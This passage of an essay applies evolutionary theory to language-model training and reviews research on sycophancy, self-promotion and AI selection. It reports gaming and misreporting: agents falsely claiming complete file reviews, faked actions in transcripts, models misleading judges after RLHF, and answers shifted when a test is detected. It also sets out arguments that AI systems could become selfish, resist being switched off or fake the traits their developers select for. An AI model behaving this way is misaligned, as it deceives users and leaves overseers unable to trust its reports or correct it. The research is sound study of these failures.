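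Training also does not necessarily amplify agreement just because raters prefer it in most comparisons. The usual method for training a reward model, known as Bradley-Terry, sets the difference in reward between two responses equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten. In the tenth, the agreeing response contains a dangerous error, and they choose the correction 99 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the average log-odds for agreement is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a higher reward on average.

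Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer can feel more supportive, and because a rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

They then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and, for each prompt, had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The model was told whether to agree or correct, so the figure might differ for responses it would give without that instruction.

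To test whether this tilt predicts behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They grouped the prompts by the tilt they had measured on a different model's responses. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction.

This outcome is partly built into the method, since selecting responses by reward favours whatever the reward favours. It is still informative that a bias measured on one model's responses also held for another's. Best-of-N also changes no parameters, so it does not test training itself. The researchers report one comparison that does, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the fine-tuned model did.

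The theory also yields a remedy, similar to the one Soubki and colleagues suggest, that penalises agreeing responses just enough to keep agreement at its initial level. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so it would not punish correct answers. But it requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested it in training.

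### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that, by its account, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

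A modest change in the weights of several signals can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering comment 0.2 below a candid one, and user feedback scores it 0.4 above. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the flattering comment's combined score is 0.08 lower than the candid one's. If both signals give the same scores but the primary signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering comment's combined score is 0.04 higher.

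OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not report how the model behaved with each change removed. Its review process did not test for sycophancy at the time. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user tests. The episode fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, since thumbs-up ratings come from the same person who wrote the prompt, but it cannot confirm the conjecture because OpenAI made several changes at once.

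Better evidence that users favour such responses comes from three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

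Participants who received the sycophantic replies considered themselves more in the right than the other participants did, by about 62, 43 and 25 per cent in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint covering two of the experiments, reports that they rated the quality of its responses 9 per cent higher in both.

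Each of these participants saw only one kind of response, and judged it as the person whose behaviour it discussed. The experiments are therefore better evidence about thumbs-up ratings than about paid raters who compare two responses to a stranger's prompt. A 9 per cent difference is not large, but training applies the same preference to many responses.

### How common sycophancy is

Estimates of flattery vary widely with how it is defined and which cases are chosen. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

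Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a much lower figure for ordinary use. The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude and 9 per cent when they did not.

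The 9 per cent and 51 per cent figures are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which agreement was a mistake, whereas many people who ask Claude for advice have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also used another version of Claude to grade the conversations, which may miss kinds of flattery it tends to produce itself.

Anthropic then tried to reduce the problem. It built artificial conversations about relationships in which users push back in typical ways, had the model write two responses to each, and used a separate copy of Claude to grade them against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained this way, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. This fits the idea that the grader's preferences determine which responses spread. But Anthropic changed many other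 things between the two versions and does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

### Flattery copied from text

If models copy flattery from human writing, they should show it after pretraining, before any rater has compared their responses. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a 2022 study found that large pretrained models tended to agree with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, a blogger who repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no sycophancy.

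Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to track three open models through training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, where 50 per cent would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a problem. The table gives the scores in per cent. The final versions of the last two models had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

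| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
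| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Different kinds of sycophancy also appear at different stages. On ELEPHANT, the pretrained models already tended to accept a user's framing, but emotional validation rose sharply during fine-tuning in all three models.

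Yang and colleagues also estimated how sycophantic the training data were by measuring how strongly each text activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. For all three models, the preferred responses in the preference data scored higher on average than the rejected ones. So there was some selection for sycophancy even where the tests showed no increase. The tests may have shown no increase because the same comparisons also rewarded qualities that work against sycophancy.

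The share of opinions on which OLMo 3 sided with the user rose by 11.7 percentage points during its final stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was one of the largest late increases, and it came from neither copying nor raters. It could be a case of trait hitchhiking, but nobody has measured whether agreement was correlated with reward in that stage.

Yao and colleagues studied 13 versions of open models and found that two forms of agreement have different origins. In the first, the model agrees with someone's claim, included in the prompt, about the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Every pretrained model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of mistakes. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so much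 of the shift was not deference.

In the second, the user objected after the model had answered: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave them up more often than its pretrained version. This weakness was present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

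The pretrained models in the table gave in to users much more readily, but their users also offered reasons and citations. Pretrained models are hard to test in conversation because they often produce malformed replies.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 series of models. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user disagree. In most series, models already gave way to the user before post-training, which increased this tendency in some cases and reduced it in others. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement initially raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points compared with a neutral remark. Late in pretraining, the developers added data containing instructions, and within 2,000 training steps the effect grew to 59 points.

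Huang and Cai also examined which questions a model gives way on. The model's behaviour after preference training predicted most of this, and its behaviour during pretraining predicted little. Models with the same pretraining but different post-training gave way on different questions. Preference training can therefore considerably change which questions a model gives way on, even when its average score stays the same.

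Imitation thus explains much of the flattery. Pretrained models already defer to claims in their prompts, and supervised fine-tuning, which seems to add most of the validation, is itself a form of imitation. But humans often don't write the fine-tuning text. Yang and colleagues note that leading models wrote a sizable part of it, and those models had gone through preference training of their own. Raters could have selected for flattery in one model, and another could then have learned it by copying the first, as a student model does in distillation. The leading models' training recipes are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether this happened.

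Cheng and colleagues found that models endorse users' actions more often than people do, which suggests that models don't simply reproduce the average human response. But the human responses in that comparison came from advice columnists and popular forum comments, and people may well be more indulgent with their friends in private.

None of the studies that compare training stages measures inflated praise for a user's work, so it is unknown how much of the praise for the weak essay comes from pretraining, from fine-tuning on examples and from raters.

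### What the evolutionary wording adds

Preference training often does not make models more agreeable, even though raters reward agreement. On the selection account, the result also depends on how the model's responses vary before training, which other traits accompany agreement, and how strongly training selects. The account therefore allows for models becoming less agreeable, and it gives researchers a condition they can check before training. It also separates a trait's origin from its spread. Imitation can produce the first agreeing responses and selection can then make them common, so finding agreement in pretrained models is not by itself evidence against selection.

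This argument does not require biology, since Shapira and colleagues derived their condition from optimisation theory. The biological vocabulary is useful mainly as a reminder to look at variation and inheritance as well as reward.

Evolution also produces behaviour that works as if it had an aim. Some orchids, without any intention to deceive, resemble female wasps closely enough to attract males, which then carry the orchids' pollen. Flattery could spread through training in the same way, even if the model has no desire to be liked. The comparison doesn't rule out such a desire, though, since training might also strengthen circuits that detect what a user hopes to hear.

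The word "ingratiation" can mislead readers about who benefits. A courtier who flatters a king may receive land or office, and an orchid that attracts wasps leaves more seeds. The only benefit to a flattering response is that the model becomes more likely to write something like it again.

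## Self-promotion: whether training favours models that praise themselves

A response can win approval by making the user look good, but it can also do so by making the model or its work look good. Jones and Pittman's self-promoter wants to seem competent. A chatbot can give that impression without wanting anything, and it can do so in three quite different ways:

- Overstated success. The student asks the chatbot to check ten quotations against their sources. It checks two and reports that it has checked them all.
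- Flattering self-description. When the student asks how patient and careful it is, the chatbot gives itself top marks.
- Self-preference. A teacher asks the chatbot to compare its own comments on the essay with a rival model's, and it prefers its own although they are no better.

Selection can explain one of these habits only if responses with the habit earned more reward in training than those without it, or if the habit accompanied another trait that earned more reward.

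### Honest and dishonest signals

A judge who cannot observe quality has to rely on signs of it, as animals often do. Red deer stags roar at their rivals for hours, which is exhausting, and a stag that hears a stronger rival usually withdraws without a fight. Suppose a reputation for strength is worth 5 units to a stag, and roaring takes 3 units from a strong stag and 7 from a weak one. Only strong stags gain by roaring, so it is a reliable sign of strength. If it took 1 unit from every stag, weak stags would roar too, and roaring would no longer distinguish the strong from the weak. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals stay honest because they burden the signaller. Later theorists added that honesty depends on the difference in burden between honest and dishonest signallers.

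Signals that are easy to produce can be misleading. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but no sting, and the stripes are no harder for a harmless fly to produce than for a wasp. Such signals can still be reliable if the sender and receiver want the same outcome, or if the receiver tests the signals and punishes senders that cheat.

A language model does not tire, so effort counts against a response in training only when it lowers the reward. The sentence "I have checked all ten quotations" takes a few tokens whether or not it is true. Checking them takes many steps, any of which can fail or use up the permitted time. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) similarly argues that as tasks become harder or more tedious, finishing them takes more work, while claiming to have finished remains easy.

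Suppose a model has done only part of a task, and a grader scores its report. An honest report gets 0.4. A false claim that the work is complete gets 0 if the grader catches it and 1 if it doesn't. If the grader catches a share c of the false claims, they score 1 − c on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever c is below 0.6. Even a grader that caught half of all false claims would therefore train the model to make them.

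Birds that eat enough harmless hoverflies stop avoiding stripes, which limits how common the mimics can become. A fixed reward model does not change in response to its mistakes. Developers can compensate by collecting new human comparisons as the language model changes. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cites two projects that did so every week.

### Answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this pressure makes wrong answers more convincing. The study used two 7-billion-parameter models, small and old by today's standards. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, but the 45 people who judged them had only three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more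 when they judged correctly.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in a larger set, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how reinforcement learning changed the judges' verdicts. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as correct.

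| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent.

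Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the imperfect reward selected for whatever persuaded the judges. The experiment does not show how strong the effect is in large models or when judges have more time.

### Agents that overstate their work

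People now often use models as agents that carry out long tasks by opening files and running programs. The user may see only the final report. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 recent models five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. All the files would have fitted into each model's working context. The prompts did not encourage cheating and asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review.

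In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The test was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file counted as reading it. The final report falsely claimed complete coverage in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Depending on the model, these misleading reports made up between 59 and 96 per cent of incomplete runs. When they left files unread, more capable models were no more candid than less capable ones in the same family.

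Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

The figure from ordinary use is lower, although it measures something slightly different. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. In one session, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent said it had made a fix that would ensure they existed. The agent had changed the code, but its program discarded every instruction for creating a table. In a separate collection of claims that agents withdrew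 after users objected, which excludes false claims that no user noticed, 69 per cent overstated success.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could have produced such reports, but test neither. One is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the developers wanted. If graders believed false claims, training would have rewarded those claims and made them more common. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. If the training tasks were easy enough, models would always have done what they reported. Developers could not then have rewarded finishing a task without also rewarding the announcement that it was finished. Selection would never have acted on false claims, because they would have appeared only when the tasks became harder.

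Graders that check models' claims would reduce specification gaming, whereas reducing goal misgeneralisation requires training on tasks that models sometimes fail to finish. OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The change may have been too narrow, or other parts of training may have continued to reward claims of success.

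A grader that reads a record of an agent's actions has better evidence than one that reads only the agent's report, provided the agent cannot alter the record. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Smyth and colleagues recount that some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts.

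Selection is therefore a plausible explanation for why models overstate their success. Wen and colleagues showed this effect in small models, and OpenAI's account of o3 suggests that it also occurs in large ones. Imitation may contribute too. People usually write reports about work they have finished, so a model that imitated these reports would tend to say it had finished even when it hadn't.

### Flattering self-description

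Psychologists have long known that people give flattering answers to questionnaires about themselves, a tendency called social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., *PNAS Nexus*, December 2024) tested language models for this bias using a standard 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and be easily upset). People generally consider neuroticism undesirable and the other four desirable.

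The researchers asked between one and 20 questions at a time and started a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at once instead of one, its average score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

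All eight models moved in the desirable direction. With ten questions instead of 20, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. These models are now more than two years old. The paper dates the tests to the last months of 2023, but it includes versions of Claude 3 from February 2024, so some tests must have been run later.

GPT-4's answer to a single question shifted about as much when the prompt said the question came from a personality test as when the model saw five questions together. The shift therefore does not seem to come only from the model keeping its answers consistent with each other. When shown five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could also identify the questions' source more than 90 per cent of the time. Salecha and colleagues conclude that models adjust their answers when they detect an evaluation.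 Rewording the questions so that high scores became undesirable roughly halved the effect, which suggests that a habit of choosing high numbers accounts for part of it.

More recent models also describe themselves favourably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, where human averages were 3.55 and 3.04. It did not score more favourably than humans on every trait, as its extraversion was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. Favourable scores are also not necessarily flattery, since developers train assistants to be calm and careful. GPT-4's answers are better evidence of flattery, because they shifted when it saw 20 questions instead of one, although its character was the same.

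The format of the questions also matters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs (2026)* measured how far instructions could push nine models towards socially desirable answers. The effect was large on ordinary rating scales but much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements.

Developers probably did not reward answers to personality tests directly. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, said that models had seen such behaviour in their training data and that RLHF had probably reinforced it. He said nobody had told a model during RLHF to answer a personality survey this way. His co-author Aadesh Salecha thought the behaviour was hard to trace to any one stage of training.

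Selection could have contributed indirectly. If raters prefer calm, friendly and conscientious replies, training could strengthen the parameters that produce them, and those parameters might also affect how the model describes itself. Favourable self-description would then be a case of trait hitchhiking. Imitation is at least as good an explanation, since people also present themselves well on personality tests. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same model the questionnaire before and after RLHF.

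### A preference that follows the assigned name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied whether models favour themselves over their competitors. In their main task, a model received its own name, a rival's name and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "hate", and had to put one of the names next to each word. A model with no preference would match its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones half the time. When used through the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made these pairings between 87 and 98 per cent of the time.

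The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, the interface for other programs. On the website, the company's hidden instructions begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT, but the API doesn't include them. When asked through the API which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o said it was Claude 2.0. The researchers could therefore assign it an identity with a single line. The table shows how often it favoured the name GPT.

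| Condition | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| API, no name given | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| API, told that it is ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| API, told that it is the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference also followed the assigned name, except that it had almost no preference between Gemini and GPT when told that it was ChatGPT. Models told that they were "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, even favoured Kingo. Models also favoured the companies behind their assigned names and, less strongly, those companies' chief executives. Gemini, however, rated its own company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, above his rivals whatever name it was given.

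The researchers then asked the model for advice on practical decisions, such as how to rate a job applicant who praised one model and dismissed another, or a chatbot built on one of them that a hospital was considering. In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to its assigned name.

Many of the reported effect sizes are very large, but they are easy to misread. They are given as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. A model's answers often hardly vary, so even a small difference can produce a large d. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average of 5.17 points to an applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. The difference is less than a fifth of a point, yet d is 0.76, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. The word task shows a strong association,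 but the bias in the practical decisions is modest. The Association for Psychological Science article *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes the study as recently submitted for publication.

A model's preference for itself does not look like the loyalty to kin that biologists explain by kin selection, because one line of text can transfer the preference to a competitor or to a model that does not exist. In kin selection, a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. According to William Hamilton's rule, this happens when rb > c, where r is the degree of relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper.

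Misdirected loyalty doesn't by itself rule out the selection account, because animals can be fooled too. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that hatch in their nests, because feeding the chicks in the nest normally benefits their own young. The more serious difficulty is that the selection account depends on a history in which training reinforced favouring the named model. This could have happened if raters preferred responses that spoke well of ChatGPT, or if developers included such responses in fine-tuning. But nobody has shown that self-preference raised a model's reward, and Lehr and colleagues give the lack of competitive selection as a reason to expect no self-preference in models.

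A simpler explanation is imitation. People associate "I" and "me" with good things, and their writing reflects this. A model that has learned this association would apply it to whatever name follows "You are". This would also explain the case of Kingo, for which the training data contained no praise to copy.

### Models as judges of their own output

Developers increasingly use models to grade the responses of other models, and a model may grade its own responses or those of its successor. *Who Judges Matters (2026)* cites several studies in which judges favoured their own writing or that of models from the same family. These results are hard to interpret because a model that writes better than its rivals should prefer its own work. Some researchers have used tasks with checkable answers or adjusted for quality in other ways, and Lehr and colleagues report that a bias remains. But this bias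 may be a preference for a style that the judge also writes in, rather than for its own work as such.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges (2026)* reports that labels attributing a text to the judge or to another model also bias verdicts, in both directions. Such bias affects research on self-promotion too. In the file-review experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 classified the agents' reports, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports. Favouritism could in principle have influenced that ranking, but not the count of unread files, which came directly from the transcripts.

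Even a strongly biased judge would not necessarily make a model more biased. Suppose a model grades four of its own comments on the weak essay. The comments deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the model adds 3 points to each because it wrote them, so the scores become 5, 7, 9 and 11. GRPO uses only how far each score is above or below the average, which the bonus doesn't change. Giving every response the same bonus has no covariance with any trait, so it doesn't select for one.

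The bias would lead training to favour the judge's usual style if some responses resembled that style more than others, or if developers used the judge to choose among responses from several models. If a successor learned both the style and the preference for it, and then became the judge, the two might strengthen each other from one model to the next. The biologist R. A. Fisher proposed a similar process for extravagant tails in birds. The offspring of a female who prefers long tails tend to inherit both the long tail and the preference. Whether this happens in language models is unknown, and none of these studies follows a judge's bias through successive models.

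There is better evidence that self-praise can arise when a model's own judgements supply the reward. Sun and colleagues had a model based on Llama 2 choose between pairs of its own responses according to written principles, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it for reinforcement learning. In early experiments, the assistant frequently began to praise itself at the end of its responses, which distorted the reward model's scores. They added a principle against self-praise to the reward model's instructions and found this markedly effective, though they give no rates. This fits the selection account, which predicts that self-praise will rise or fall depending on the reward.

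This requires only that the judge give credit for praise, not that it recognise or favour its own work. In a related case, Yang, He and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. Not every judge rewards such text so readily. The same researchers cite a test in which fixed persuasive texts that contained nothing about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4's answers.

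## Natural selection, breeding and the market for models

Sun and colleagues could curb their assistant's self-praise because they decided what training rewarded. No single group has that much control over the population of models that companies release, imitate and retire. Researchers disagree about who or what selects among these models, and about which traits selection will favour.

### From competition to selfishness

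The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects it to favour selfish systems. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between states will weaken people's control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

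Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon become rare, even though lions don't know this. Hendrycks adds that an AI system that takes over a person's job often behaves selfishly in this sense. This definition is so broad that it would also include a popular tractor that replaced farm workers. The conclusion is therefore alarming only if the systems also deceive people or resist their control.

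The argument depends mostly on the second step. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, which puts pressure on the first company to loosen its rule. Companies might also check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after some months without a mistake because checking costs money.

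Hendrycks finds signs of this in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself. Developers of language models discovered some of the models' abilities only after release. Each change brought better performance and less insight into how the system worked. But a single company with no rivals might have made the same changes because the newer methods worked better. A system that is hard to inspect is also not necessarily selfish.

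For the third step, Hendrycks lists traits that could help a system spread. Some are harmless, such as being useful, but he also lists merely seeming useful, gaining resources and being difficult to switch off. Already in 2023, he mentioned sycophancy as a way for a model to seem useful. He also doubts that the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would protect people. Animals may help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable system, much as ravens have little to offer people. Kin selection would not protect people either, since AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to people.

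Hendrycks thinks one careful company could not prevent this outcome, because less careful companies would build systems that outcompete its own. But he does not consider it inevitable, and he recommends designing the motivations of AI agents carefully, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Domestication as the better comparison

Boudry and Friederich object that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. In the first step, it means any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, which includes dog breeding. In the third step, it has to mean blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a result in mind, because breeding often produces docile animals. Hendrycks sets the difference aside in an appendix, arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's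 conditions hold, but they say it is decisive for predicting which traits will spread.

They propose domestication as the better comparison. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Developers have similar control over AI systems because they decide which ones to build, release and develop further. If they reject systems that deceive people or seek power, those traits lower fitness too.

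Domestication can still produce something dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. The reply is therefore only that the outcome depends on what the selectors want.

The comparison with breeding also faces the objection that developers don't understand how their models work. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They admit that breeders also had unpleasant surprises, as when a dormant gene became active again and made a variety of potato poisonous.

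A more serious objection is that a capable system could work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this to protect selfish aims only if it already had such aims, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. For the process to count as Darwinian, systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This reply answers the claim that natural selection will produce deceptive systems, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that deception could arise in other ways.

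They agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing time. Such systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. The two sides therefore disagree less about the effects of blind selection than about the second step, whether people will lose control of reproduction.

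### What breeding can guarantee

Belyaev's foxes, bred for tameness, show what people can achieve when they control which animals breed. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, described the method in a 1999 article. The researchers started with 130 foxes from fur farms. Every month they offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and they usually allowed no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females to breed. They did not train the foxes, so that any change would come from heredity. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups belonged to the tamest class, and by the twentieth 35 per cent did.

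The same institute later bred another line of foxes for aggression towards people, and those foxes became fiercer. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that what a breeder selects for matters more than the fact of selection itself.

Breeding also made the tamest foxes whimper for attention and lick the experimenters, which is slightly different from being unafraid. A test that rewards a friendly response to the tester can favour animals that seek the tester's attention. Similarly, people who select models for being pleasant and obliging may also get flattery. Sycophancy would then be a product of successful domestication.

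Biologists call traits like the foxes' spotted coats and floppy ears the domestication syndrome, because several domestic species seem to share some of them. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had caused the changes. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the animals' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those foxes were already tame or spotted long before Belyaev began, so these traits can't have originated in his experiment. Lord and colleagues also pointed out that a trait can become common by chance in a small breeding population.

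Trut's figures suggest that the traits need separate explanations. About 12 per cent of the foxes in the tame population had a white star on the forehead, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary farm foxes. But floppy ears were rare in both groups, at about 0.2 per cent. Trut and other biologists defended the original interpretation in replies to Lord and colleagues in 2020.

This dispute makes the foxes a weaker example of trait hitchhiking, although selection for tameness could still have helped spread a trait that already existed. When a model becomes more flattering during training, we can likewise ask whether the flattery was already present and whether it increased by chance.

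### Many breeders and open ecosystems

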